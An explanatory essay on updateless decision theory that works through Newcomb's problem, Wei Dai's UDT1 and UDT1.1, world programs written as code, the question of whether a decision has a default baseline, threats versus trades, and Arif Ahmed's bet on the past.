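# Counterfactuals and causal language in updateless decision theory

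## What does an updateless agent choose, and how?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Most of the field uses one rule, which is to maximise expected utility. For each option, the agent lists the possible outcomes, gives each a probability and a utility (a number for how good it is), multiplies the two, and adds up the products. It then chooses the option with the highest total. Suppose someone who cares only about dollars can either keep $40 or toss a fair coin to win $100 or nothing. They value the toss at 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, which is more than 40, so they choose the toss.

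The rule uses the probability of each outcome *if the agent takes a given option*. The agent will take only one option, so the totals for the others concern courses of events that never happen. A claim about what would be the case if something were so is a counterfactual. The rule doesn't specify which counterfactuals belong in the sum, and decision theorists have disagreed about this for more than half a century. The choice makes no difference for the coin toss, since every candidate gives a probability of 0.5.

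Updateless decision theory (UDT) is one of the newer positions in this dispute. Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. An updateless agent judges its options by its prior, the probabilities it assigns before taking any observation into account, so possibilities that its observations rule out still count in its choice.

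### Newcomb's problem

Much of the dispute concerns a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the agent's choice. If it predicted one-boxing, it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and if it predicted two-boxing, it left that box empty. The agent knows all of this.

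| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would cause, holding fixed everything they do not cause. The predictor finished its work before the agent arrived, so the agent's act does not affect what is in the opaque box. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is there. Since q is the same for both acts, one-boxing is worth q × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever q is. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the causal agent as one that treats itself as an uncaused cause, because it ignores the causal links leading into its own decision.

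Evidential decision theory is the view that an agent should rank acts by the outcomes it expects given that it does them. The agent uses ordinary conditional probability and treats its own act as evidence like any other fact. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, whichever way the agent chooses. Given one-boxing, the million is there with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is $990,000. Given two-boxing, the probability is 0.01, so the expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The evidential agent therefore takes one box, as it would with any predictor more than 50.05% accurate.

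Both answers have had defenders ever since. Two-boxers argue that the money is already either there or not, so leaving a visible $1,000 on the table cannot help, while one-boxers reply that they are the ones who end up rich. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, sides with the one-boxers but thinks evidential decision theory does even worse on another problem, the smoking lesion. In this problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. An evidential agent who would enjoy smoking abstains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, even though abstaining does not remove it. People on the forum wanted a theory that recommends both taking one box and smoking.

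### Dai's proposal, step by step

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code S and a string of bits X that contains all its memories and sensory data. It has to return some string Y as its decision. Advising it to "run S" would not help, because the question is what S should be.

The agent considers what follows if S, given input X, returns Y rather than some other string Z. Dai starts with abstract computations and leaves physics for later. Any program that calls S on input X will receive Y, and an agent that knows the program can trace how the rest of the run would differ if S returned Z instead. Dai calls these differences the computational consequences of Y. He then widens the class to logical consequences, which also cover programs that never call S but call a related routine S′. S′ might always give the same output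 as S, return only the first bit of that output, or agree with S on only some inputs. In each case, someone who learned the output of S could infer something about the output of S′. This relation is logical dependence, and it requires no signal between the two computations.

Dai treats the universe as another program, which contains S. A world program describes the world as a computation that contains the agent's decision procedure and returns an outcome. The agent will usually be unsure which program its world is, so its designer gives it a list of candidates and a utility function U over their execution histories. An execution history is the complete record of how a program runs. In the simplest case, the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in the others. Its preferences then split into a probability for each program, which serves as the prior, and a utility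 for each way that program might run.

On receiving X, the agent goes through the possible outputs one at a time. For each Y it forms a probability distribution P_Y over execution histories E, and it computes

```
EU(Y) = sum over all E of  P_Y(E) × U(E)
```

The agent returns the Y with the highest total. For simplicity, Dai describes this as a brute-force search, but he expects a real system to do something cleverer.

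The hard part is finding P_Y. The agent cannot do this by running the world programs, because they contain S, and the agent is still trying to settle the output of S. It also cannot deduce everything that follows from a given output, since real reasoners are not logically omniscient. Dai therefore assumes a "mathematical intuition" module that somehow supplies reasonable beliefs about the consequences of each possible output. He acknowledges that assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims was an unsolved problem when he wrote, and he calls even the use of expected utility for this kind of uncertainty a placeholder. He also lists a second open problem, which is how to translate preferences about the physical universe faithfully into preferences about programs.

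*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formally defines the proposal. The mathematical intuition module is a function M(X, Y, E) that returns the probability that E would be the execution history if the algorithm were to return Y on input X. The only condition is that, for each pair of X and Y, these probabilities must be non-negative and add up to one. M need not even have the full source code of the world programs, so long as it can produce the probabilities.

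### Newcomb's problem as a program

A short world program shows both what the formula achieves and how much of the work M does. Let the predictor make its forecast in the most direct way possible, by running the agent's own code on the input the agent will later receive:

```
def world():
    forecast = S("newcomb")
    if forecast == "one box":
        opaque = 1000000
    else:
        opaque = 0
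    act = S("newcomb")
    if act == "one box":
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

S appears twice in the program with the same input, once as the forecast and once as the act. If S returns "one box", the opaque box holds $1,000,000 and the agent takes only that box, so the program returns $1,000,000. If S returns "two boxes", the opaque box is empty and the agent takes both, so the program returns $1,000. The agent therefore returns "one box". The other two payoffs in the table, $1,001,000 and $0, cannot occur in this program because S would have to give different answers to the same input.

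This argument works only if M's probabilities reflect the fact that the two calls agree, which McAllister's conditions do not require. Suppose M assigned probability q to the forecast being "one box" under both outputs. The totals would be q × 1,000,000 for one-boxing and q × 1,000,000 + 1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent would take both boxes, as a causal decision theorist would. With code this simple, those probabilities would be clearly wrong. The right probabilities are much less clear when the first line reads `forecast = Predict(S, "newcomb")` and `Predict` is a long program that analyzes the agent's code using its own shortcuts. In an example of this kind, Dai has the agent examine the predictor's code and estimate its accuracy. If M assigns probability 0.99 to `Predict` matching S, whichever output S returns, the totals are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

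Those are the numbers an evidential theorist would get, and one reading of the proposal explains why. LessWrong presents UDT as evaluating consequences evidentially, with P_Y as the prior conditioned on the agent's output. Dai's original text leaves this open. He writes of "consequences" and "effects" and leaves the module to produce the distribution.

### Why the agent does not update

In this procedure, the agent never uses X to revise the probabilities of the world programs. Dai argues that the effect of updating still appears wherever it is useful, so the agent avoids the failures in ordinary life that would come from ignoring its evidence.

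His example is an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent sees the balls drawn one by one, and before each draw it states a probability that the next ball is red. A logarithmic rule scores the predictions, and the agent wants the best average score over all possible orders of the balls. Suppose the input X records that the first ball was red. The agent's output on X has no effect in orders that begin with white, so those orders add the same amount to the total for every candidate output and don't affect the choice. Among the orders that begin with red, the second ball is red four times in nine, so the best output is 4/9. Bayes' rule gives the same figure, but the agent reaches it without setting any probability to zero.

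The two methods give different answers when a world in which the agent never receives X still depends on what S would return if the agent did receive it. Both predictors and ordinary people create such worlds. In an example from LessWrong, Alice has threatened to beat Bob up if he steals from her. Suppose, for illustration, that she loses 100 if he steals and another 50 if she carries out the threat, and that Bob steals with probability 0.9 from people who let thefts go and 0.01 from people who retaliate. Once Bob has stolen, retaliating only adds to Alice's loss, so a causal agent doesn't do it. Judged from the prior, however, letting thefts go loses Alice 0.9 × 100 = 90 on average, while retaliating loses her 0.01 × 150 = 1.5. An updateless Alice therefore retaliates even in the unlikely case that Bob steals anyway. Counterfactual mugging, the best-known example of this sort, replaces Bob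 with a predictor that, on one outcome of a coin toss, pays only agents who would hand over money on the other outcome.

### From single outputs to policies

In the 2009 version, now called UDT1, the agent picks an output for the input it has actually received. By February 2010 Dai had found a case where this goes wrong and proposed a revision, UDT1.1.

In Dai's case, someone copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. If the choices differ, each copy gets $10, and if they match, neither gets anything. Copy 1 wants to know what S(1) = A implies about S(2). Suppose it implies S(2) = A. Then by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = B, and both options are worth nothing. Suppose instead that it implies S(2) = B. Then by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = A, both options look equally good, and copy 1 breaks the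 tie by taking A. Copy 2 runs the same code, reasons the same way and also takes A, so neither gets anything. A designer could build an M that treats the two copies differently and happens to get this right, but then the designer would have solved the problem and built the solution into M.

In the revision, the agent chooses a policy before using its input. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. The two copies have four policies to choose from: both choose A, both choose B, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, or the reverse. The last two are worth $10 to each copy. Both copies compare the same list and break the tie in the same way, so they pick the same policy. Each then looks up the action for its own number and takes it. In McAllister's notation, M now takes a policy f in place of an input and an output, and the agent maximises the sum of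 M(f, E) × U(E). The calculation does not depend on any input, so the agent could do it once and remember the result.

A variant on LessWrong has no tie. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation of it that saw the coin land the other way would have chosen differently. Suppose a UDT1 agent treats the simulation's answer as independent of its own and assigns probability r to that answer being "$20". Its expected payoff is then 20r dollars for taking $20 and 10(1 − r) dollars for taking $10, so it takes $10 if r is below one third. A UDT1.1 agent compares policies, finds that "always take $20" is best, and takes $20.

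*UDT1.01*, a later recap on the Alignment Forum, explains the failure in terms of game theory, treating the agent in each possible situation as a separate player. Even though all the players share one utility function, they can get stuck where no single player gains by switching but a joint switch would help everyone. Choosing the policy as a whole avoids this problem but requires far more computation. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each of ten steps, there are 1,023 histories at which the agent might have to act, and so 2 to the power 1,023 policies, a number with 308 digits. The recap also notes that a full description of how the environment responds to each policy is larger still, and that UDT1.1 assumes this description is part of the agent's prior.

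### Neighbouring theories

Several related theories share most of the machinery of Dai's. Dai wrote his post partly because Yudkowsky had been slow to publish timeless decision theory, and Dai and others on the forum had been trying to guess its outline. The post prompted Yudkowsky to publish a summary in August 2009. In timeless decision theory, the agent chooses as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it implements, and therefore every other instance of that computation. It works out the alternatives by intervening on a causal graph. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Dai and Vladimir Nesov might have solved a problem that his theory left open. *Updateless decision theories*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, names Dai and Nesov as joint inventors of the updateless approach. In Nesov's variant, ambient decision theory, the agent looks for its influence wherever facts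 about its action imply facts about the world. Others developed this idea with agents that search for proofs.

Functional decision theory came later, in a 2017 paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. On this view, an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision function wherever that function is computed. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes that this requires supposing something mathematically impossible, since a function that outputs A on some input cannot output B on it. A conditional with an impossible "if" part is called a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares give no method for working out probabilities under such a supposition, and they flag this as the main open question for their theory. Schwarz doubts that they need such a supposition. An agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is true of some agents and false of others and contradicts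 no mathematics. Dai has not adopted the causal graphs. Soares recalls, in a remark quoted on LessWrong, that Dai hopes the right treatment will follow from conditioning on a probability distribution that represents uncertainty about logic.

These disagreements concern the same two terms in Dai's formula. The agent in the Newcomb program compares P_Y for "one box" with P_Z for "two boxes". But S is a definite piece of code and "newcomb" a definite input, so S("newcomb") has only one value, just as 7 × 8 does. At least one of the two distributions therefore covers runs that the program cannot have. The formula contains only a total for each output and an instruction to choose the output with the largest total. It has no term for an earlier state that the decision replaces, such as an opaque box that was empty until the decision filled it, although Dai's phrasing, in which S returns one string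 "instead of" another, suggests a replacement. This leaves open what P_Y and P_Z are, and whether either describes a change.

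## Is there a default state of the world before the decision?

One contributor to the forum discussions of UDT denies that an updateless agent has a default state of the world, meaning a state without the agent's decision in it. On this view, the agent can only compare the states that would follow from its alternative decisions with each other. Painting a white fence green is different, because the fence starts out white and the effect of the painting is the difference between that state and the green one.

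Other descriptions of decision theory seem to include a default. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes every theory as starting with the agent's current model of the world, adding the act under consideration, and then adjusting the rest of the model to fit. Evidential decision theory makes large adjustments, causal decision theory makes minimal ones, and functional decision theory falls in between. The current model looks like a default, but the theories evaluate only the adjusted versions. The paper also observes that everything in the real world led to the act the agent actually takes, so a world with a different act must differ in other ways too. A complete description of the real world would therefore already contain the act, and the starting model leaves it out only because that model is incomplete.

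### Three candidates for a default

"Default" could mean the world just before the act, what happens if the agent does nothing, or what the agent, before it finishes deliberating, expects to do. We can test all three meanings with the Newcomb program in the previous section.

If someone pauses the program just before the line `act = S("newcomb")`, the predictor has already made its forecast, and the opaque box either holds $1,000,000 or is empty. This paused state has no payoff, because the program has not returned anything yet. Dai's utility function applies to complete execution histories, and completing this one requires an output from S. The paused state also depends on the decision, because the forecast line has already called S. An agent that is still working out its output therefore faces two possible paused states. Holding the paused state fixed while comparing acts, as causal theories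 do, doesn't give it a payoff either.

In a problem with no predictor, such as the coin toss, the state before the act is the same under every option. The $40 already in the person's pocket is the payoff of keeping the money, which is one of the two options, so it isn't a default separate from them.

Doing nothing is an option in the same way. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem can walk away from both boxes. "Walk away" is then a third possible output of S, and the program must include a line that returns $0 for it. The predictor foresees this too, so one of the boxes the agent leaves behind is empty. The three payoffs are now $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0, with doing nothing the worst. If S instead ran forever, the forecast line would never finish, and the program would return no payoff.

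The value of inaction can also depend on the rest of the agent's policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a game in which Alice draws a card at random, High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Suppose, for illustration, that she then loses p² dollars, where p is Bob's probability that the card is High, and that Bob can work out her policy. If Alice shows Low cards and hides High ones, Bob takes her silence to mean High, so staying silent costs her $1. If she never shows a card, her silence leaves p at 0.5 and costs her $0.25. The value of silence on a High card therefore depends on what she would have done with a Low one. An updateless Alice never shows her card, because that policy costs her $0.25 on average, while showing only Low cards costs her $0.50.

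The remaining candidate is the agent's own forecast of what it will do. Partway through deliberating about Newcomb's problem, the agent might give itself a 70% chance of one-boxing. It then expects 0.7 × $1,000,000 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $700,300. No run of the program returns $700,300. The figure describes the agent's state of knowledge, and it rises to $1,000,000 when the agent settles on one-boxing, even though the contents of the box haven't changed. The agent also doesn't use the 70% to rank its possible outputs, because it evaluates each output Y using P_Y, the distribution for that output.

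For a causal agent, a forecast of its own act can matter more. In *Can you control the past?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) considers a causal agent that starts with a 1% probability that the million is in the opaque box. If it notices that it is about to two-box, it might lower that probability to nearly zero. The expected value it assigns to one-boxing would then fall from $10,000 to about $0, but two-boxing would still be worth $1,000 more. Carlsmith notes that in some other problems, this kind of recalculation makes the causal agent's choice unstable.

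### Programs with no free variable

Control problems usually have a free variable. For example, an engineer might have a formula that gives a room's temperature for each heater setting, and look for the best setting. The current setting would then be a natural default. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, argues that an updateless agent's problem has no such variable.

Nesov starts from a model of Newcomb's problem by Vladimir Slepnev, who also worked on these theories. In the model, `world()` calls `agent()` twice, like the Newcomb program above, and `agent()` returns 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. Neither program has any parameters. Nesov calls such programs constant, since their code alone determines what they return. Replacing each call to `agent()` with the agent's code leaves a single block of code with nothing to set, so the calls are not a free variable.

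His next version shows why it is a mistake to treat the visible call as the variable:

```
def world2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Here `agent2()` is the predictor's program. It is known to compute the same output as `agent()`, but its code may look completely different, so someone searching for the agent's code would find it only in the last line. If they varied only that call, two-boxing would come out $1,000 ahead whatever `agent2()` returned, as it does for a causal agent. But the two programs always agree, so `world2()` can return only $1,000,000 or $1,000. A commenter under the post asks why the agent shouldn't just replace the call to itself with each possible action and run the result, and the reply points to `world2()`.

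The simplest procedure in *Towards a New Decision Theory* has the same limitation. Dai first has the AI search the world program for every call to S on input X. This finds both calls in `world()` but misses `agent2()`, which the AI can find only by following logical consequences more generally.

In a third version, the problem statement does supply a free variable:

```
def world3(action):
    box1 = 1000
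    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if action == 2 else 0)
```

The agent's output goes into `world3` as `action`. This is the same problem as `world2()`, but Nesov thinks the explicit parameter makes it harder to solve correctly, because it draws attention to how the payoff depends on `action` and away from how it depends on `agent2()`, although both matter equally. To fix this, he defines a new program, `world3′()`, that returns `world3(agent())`. The agent then forgets where `agent()` was inserted into `world3` and works out all the dependencies from scratch. In the comments he adds that the call that produces the action could be to another program that computes the same output, so the world program need not contain the code that the agent knows as its own.

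The agent controls such a program by inference. For `world2()`, it can prove that if `agent()` returns 1, the program returns 1,000,000, and that if `agent()` returns 2, the program returns 1,000. Nesov calls a statement of this form a moral argument, because proving it justifies the agent in returning 1. When the agent returns 1, the "if" part of the second implication is false, but the agent normally cannot prove this in advance, which keeps the implications from contradicting one another. The moral argument contains no default. If the agent assumes nothing about its own output, it can infer only that `world2()` returns one of the two amounts, and its uncertainty about which one does not correspond to a third result of the program.

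Nesov holds that there is no default state and that the problem doesn't need to specify the alternative states either. There is one actual environment, and the agent needs a utility only for that environment. The alternatives come from the agent's reasoning about what the environment would return given each decision.

This argument is easiest to apply to an agent that knows its own code. A contributor to *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread, defends the approach by arguing that an AI that knows its source code S could potentially define the consequences of doing X as whatever follows logically from "S outputs X". The contributor sees no comparable definition in physical terms, since even a superintelligent AI could not know every physical detail of itself. But the contributor does not know how to apply the theory to humans. People can't read their own source code,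 so they can't check Nesov's claim about themselves by substituting that code into a world program.

### Why a ranking needs no baseline

A baseline would be useful for saying how much good a decision did, but the agent doesn't need one to choose. Let c be the value of any proposed default. If the agent measures each option from c, the difference between two options is

```
(EU(Y) − c) − (EU(Z) − c) = EU(Y) − EU(Z)
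```

The baseline cancels out when two options are compared. The table shows this for a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can also walk away. The baselines include the payoff of two-boxing and the $700,300 that the agent expected while undecided.

| Output of S | Payoff | Payoff minus $1,000 | Payoff minus $700,300 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $999,000 | $299,700 |
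| Two boxes | $1,000 | $0 | −$699,300 |
| Walk away | $0 | −$1,000 | −$700,300 |

One-boxing is $999,000 ahead of two-boxing in every column. The baseline determines whether two-boxing counts as a gain, a loss or breaking even, but it doesn't change the order of the options.

The baseline can differ between world programs, as long as each program's probability is the same for every option. Suppose the prior gives one program probability 0.6 and another 0.4. Subtracting $10 from every payoff in the first and $50 from every payoff in the second lowers each option's expected payoff by 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = $26, so the ranking of the options stays the same.

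The ranking of the options can change if the baseline depends on the option. Suppose the agent measures its payoff from the amount in the opaque box just before it acts. One-boxing scores $1,000,000 − $1,000,000 = $0, and two-boxing scores $1,000 − $0 = $1,000, so two-boxing comes first. This is the two-boxer's argument that taking the second box always adds $1,000 to whatever is already there. For an updateless agent, using this baseline means subtracting a different amount from each option, because the amount in the box depends on what S returns. An agent that ranked its options this way would get $1,000 when it could have had $1,000,000.

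### The prior as a starting point

An updateless agent starts from its prior, which is a set of probabilities and not a state of the world. Having a prior is therefore consistent with there being no default state, though one could object that the prior is itself a kind of default. Unlike a constant baseline, the prior can affect which option ranks highest.

In counterfactual mugging, for example, the predictor asks for $100 if a coin lands tails, and if it lands heads, pays $10,000 to agents that would have handed over the $100 on tails. If the prior probability of heads is h, a policy of paying is worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Paying is worth $4,950 when h = 0.5, but −$49.50 when h = 0.005, so the agent refuses in the second case. It also refuses if its starting probabilities already include the fact that the coin landed tails, because h is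 then zero.

The theory therefore needs a way to specify which probabilities count as the prior. Carlsmith suspects that an attractive version of evidential decision theory would need something similar. The agent would follow the policy it would have wanted to commit to from a position that "forgets" some of what it now knows. Such an agent sometimes chooses a payoff it knows for certain to be lower, but he does not think this is a decisive objection. He does find it "extremely unclear what epistemic position you should evaluate policies from", and what policy any such position would recommend.

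*Embedded Agency* raises the related difficulty that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. This is plausible when the prior contains every possibility, but much less so for an agent that is smaller than the world it reasons about, since such an agent may encounter possibilities it never represented. Dai's designer can at least write a prior into a program, but for a person it is not obvious which point in life the prior should come from.

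### Threats and trades

Threats seem to require a default, since a threat makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010), a LessWrong post, uses "blackmail" to include extortion in general and takes the default to be what happens if the other party does nothing. A blackmailer leaves the victim with two options that are both worse than the default, one of which is better for the blackmailer. In ordinary trade, the default is worse for the recipient than the options on offer.

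Suppose one person threatens to destroy the agent's $1,000 car unless the agent pays $300, and another offers to sell the agent a car worth $1,000 for $300.

| | Threat | Offer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent pays | −$300 | +$700 |
| Agent refuses | −$1,000 | $0 |

The payoffs in the "Threat" column are those in the "Offer" column minus $1,000. Subtracting the same amount from both options doesn't change their ranking, and paying is $700 better in each column. An agent that compares only these two options therefore has to treat the threat and the offer alike. Yet many people want to refuse threats and accept good trades. The post considers what makes the default special, given that it is no longer possible once the threat or offer has arrived. It tentatively answers that "blackmail" is how the mind's suggestion not to cooperate feels from the inside, rather than a simple property of the decision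 problem.

The commenters propose several other definitions of the default. One is an existing Schelling point, an outcome that people tend to converge on without having to agree on it. On this view, people call a threat blackmail when it pushes them below that point. Usually the outcome is doing nothing, but not always. Someone who demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond seems to be blackmailing the parent, although doing nothing would leave the child to drown. Another commenter concludes that the default is what the other party morally ought to do. People would then have to settle their moral disagreements before they could agree on what counts as a threat. When firefighters strike, for example, the union and city hall can each accuse the other of putting people in danger.

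A different proposal is to ask what the other party would do if they didn't think the agent responded to incentives. Someone who would still rescue the child is blackmailing the parent by asking for money, while someone who wouldn't is offering a trade. The proposer notes that this gives people a reason to become crueller, so that their threats will look like offers. Another commenter objects that an agent that can't respond to incentives isn't well defined. Another suggestion is that the default is whatever takes no time, money or effort from the other party. But someone who enjoys blowing up cars and demands $10,000 not to do it is still making a threat.

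An updateless agent can often tell the two cases apart by comparing policies, without any of these definitions. Suppose the blackmailer can foresee the agent's policy and threatens only people who would pay. A policy of paying is worth −$300, while refusing is worth $0 because the threat never comes. Suppose the seller also approaches only people who would buy. A policy of buying is worth $700, and refusing is worth $0. The agent therefore refuses threats and accepts the trade. Most people would call the $0 from refusing threats the default, but here it is the outcome of a policy. One reply under the post compares this to counterfactual mugging, with the other player in place of the coin. The possibility of never receiving the offer still matters to the agent's choice, even after the agent sees that the offer has arrived.

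This result depends on how the blackmailer responds. If the blackmailer threatens everyone who would pay and a fraction r of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing loses 1,000r dollars on average, so it is better than paying only if r is below 0.3.

One participant asks why "they never threatened me" deserves more attention than any other possibility that didn't happen, such as the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a joke deity, handing over $1,000. Another replies that a convincing commitment to a policy of refusing would have prevented the threat, but no policy could bring the monster into existence. The first participant wants a formal account of that difference. An updateless agent needs one too, because it has to know what follows from each policy before it can compare them.

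Real blackmailers also choose policies of their own. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, an explanatory post, allows for "telepathic robots" that can see the player's strategy and respond to it mechanically, without trying to maximise anything. The blackmailer in the example above is such a robot. According to the post, UDT is meant for a single player and offers little guidance when several players have different utility functions. A blackmailer might threaten everyone, whatever their policies. In that case r is 1, and paying $300 is better than losing the car. But a blackmailer who expected every victim to refuse would have less reason to threaten everyone. UDT does not specify which side should adapt to the other.

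Bargaining theory uses an explicit baseline called the disagreement point, which is what each person gets if they fail to agree. In the solution John Nash proposed in 1950, two people choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over this point. Suppose they are dividing $100 and their utility is measured in dollars. If both would get nothing without a deal, each receives $50. If the first person would get $20 without a deal and the second would still get nothing, the first receives $60, the share x that maximises (x − 20)(100 − x). Because the baseline affects the answer, each side has a reason to try to move it with threats. But the disagreement point results from what both people do when talks fail, so it is not a state of the world before either has decided anything.

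## What does it mean to say that a decision changes the past?

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's payoff depends on what the predictor did earlier, so one-boxing can seem to change the past. The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a bet that makes this description seem stranger, because the bet needs no predictor and the relevant past can be millions of years old. He calls it "Betting on the Past" in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014).

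### Ahmed's bet

Bob has a slip of paper with a proposition P written on it. He tells Alice that she must take one of two bets.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Before Alice chooses, Bob tells her that P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now. Alice believes him. She also believes in soft determinism, the view that she is free to take either bet even though, at every past time, some cause already determined which one she would take.

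Let p be Alice's probability that P is true. If she uses the same p for both bets, their expected payoffs are

```
Bet 1:  10p − (1 − p)   =  11p − 1
Bet 2:  p − 10(1 − p)   =  11p − 10
```

Bet 1 is $9 ahead whatever p is. Ahmed argues that causal decision theory therefore recommends Bet 1, since nothing Alice does now affects the distant past.

But if Alice takes Bet 1, the past caused her to take it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She never wins or loses $10. When p is 0.5, the calculation gives Bet 1 an expected value of $4.50 and Bet 2 an expected value of −$4.50, although Alice can work out in advance that she would lose $1 on Bet 1 and win $1 on Bet 2.

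Ahmed published the argument as *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* (2014). In a draft, *Causal Decision Theory is false*, he adds that a bookmaker could repeat the offer and win $1 every time from someone who takes Bet 1. Everyone he tried the case on, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causal decision theorists among them agreed, but denied that their theory recommends Bet 1. Philosophers have since proposed repairs to the theory. *Decision, causality, and predetermination* proposes one in which the agent assumes that each option is compatible with whatever her decision does not affect.

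An updateless agent takes Bet 2. A world program shows why:

```
def world():
    P = (unfold(past) == "bet 2")
    act = S("bets")
    if act == "bet 1":
        return 10 if P else -1
    else:
        return 1 if P else -10
```

Here `past` is a complete description of the world at some early date. The function `unfold` applies the laws of nature to it, step by step, until Alice chooses, and returns the bet she takes. Alice's deliberation is one of those steps, so `unfold(past)` always equals `S("bets")`. If S returns "bet 2", the program returns 1, and if S returns "bet 1", it returns −1. An agent that varied only the visible call to S would conclude that Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2, which is the mistake that Nesov's `world2()` illustrates.

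### A dispute over the word "change"

In a forum discussion of this bet, one post considers a version about the state of the world yesterday. The post argues that an agent using logical decision theory, an umbrella term for functional, updateless and related theories, was already running its algorithm yesterday, so by choosing Bet 2 it "can change yesterday's world and make the proposition true". The post adds that this influence would probably disappear if the bet concerned a much earlier time, such as the birth of the universe.

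The contributor who denied that there is a default state was replying to this post, and argued that Alice can make P true without changing yesterday's world. If she takes Bet 2, yesterday's world was always one in which P is true, and only what people know about yesterday changes. The contributor also said the date doesn't matter because Alice is influencing what the past state leads to, which is in the future.

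The author apologised for the wording and agreed that "change" was a poor term. The reply had also suggested that P might really be a claim about Alice's future act, which even a causal theorist can say she influences. To rule out that reading, the author proposed a version in which someone made a perfect prediction a hundred years ago and left a note about the state of the world at the time. Bob now settles the bet by checking the note, without looking at what Alice does. The author thought causal decision theory would clearly recommend Bet 1 in this version, just as it recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

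The note is also a problem for part of the reply. What an old state of the world leads to may be in the future, but the writing on the note is a century old. If Alice takes Bet 2, the note has favoured Bet 2 all that time. An updateless agent that takes this into account is therefore comparing alternatives that differ in the past as well as in what the past leads to. The reply's other point still holds, because the writing on the note never changes.

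### Four readings

"The decision changes the past" can mean at least four things.

| Reading | What it says about Alice if she takes Bet 2 | Is it coherent? |
|---|---|---|
| One past fact replaces another | P was false, and her choice turned it into a truth | No |
| The alternatives have different pasts | P is true in the history with Bet 2 and false in the history with Bet 1 | Yes |
| The agent makes a claim about the past true | Her choice settles that P was true all along | Yes, if "makes" does not mean "causes" |
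| Only knowledge changes | She was unsure about P and now knows it is true | Yes, but it does not explain why she should take Bet 2 |

The problem with replacing a past fact is familiar from work on time travel. In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, David Lewis (1976) argues that a thing changes when its earlier and later stages differ. The events of a single moment have no earlier and later stages, so they can no more change than numbers can. In his example, Tim travels back to 1920 and, one day in 1921, prepares to shoot his grandfather, who died in bed in 1957. Lewis argues that the "original" 1921, in which Grandfather survived, and the "new" 1921, in which Tim is lying in wait, are the same year. He compares it to a place where a railway line crosses over itself, which a passenger reaches after five miles and again after seven. So if Grandfather survived 1921, Tim does not kill him that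 year.

According to Smith (2026), in *On Lewis's Way Out*, to change the past would be to do something that did not occur, so the same thing would both have occurred and not have occurred. Treading on a leaf that nobody trod on that day would be as contradictory as committing a murder that never happened. Bernstein, in *Paradoxes of Time Travel to the Future*, counts the impossibility of genuinely changing the past among Lewis's views that philosophers now treat as the default.

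The past could be replaced if time had a second dimension, so that 1921 went one way at one point along that dimension and another way at a later point. *The Paradoxes of Time Travel: 50 Years Later* (2026) traces related ideas back at least to 1935. Lewis allows that time might be like this but doubts that the usual time travel stories describe it. A traveller who went back to his childhood would not find his playmates there, because they would be at a different point along the second dimension. The extra dimension would not help Alice, because to turn P from false to true by taking Bet 2, she would have to take Bet 2 in a world whose past had determined that she would take Bet 1.

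The reading on which the alternatives have different pasts avoids this problem. *Decision-making under determinism* explains why the pasts must differ if the laws stay the same. The distant past and the laws together settle what Alice does, so her choice cannot vary while both are held fixed. Ahmed accepts this, and thinks that people who deliberate should see themselves as choosing between worlds that differ in their pasts as well as their futures. The past differences are usually microscopic and matter to nobody, but the payoff of Bob's bet depends on them. Ahmed finds it misleading to picture a decision as a fork in a road, and prefers to think of a choice between roads that "were separate all along". Alice's choice does not alter the past in either world. The claim that the past would have been different if she had chosen differently is a backtracking counterfactual, which compares two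 whole histories rather than two stages of one history.

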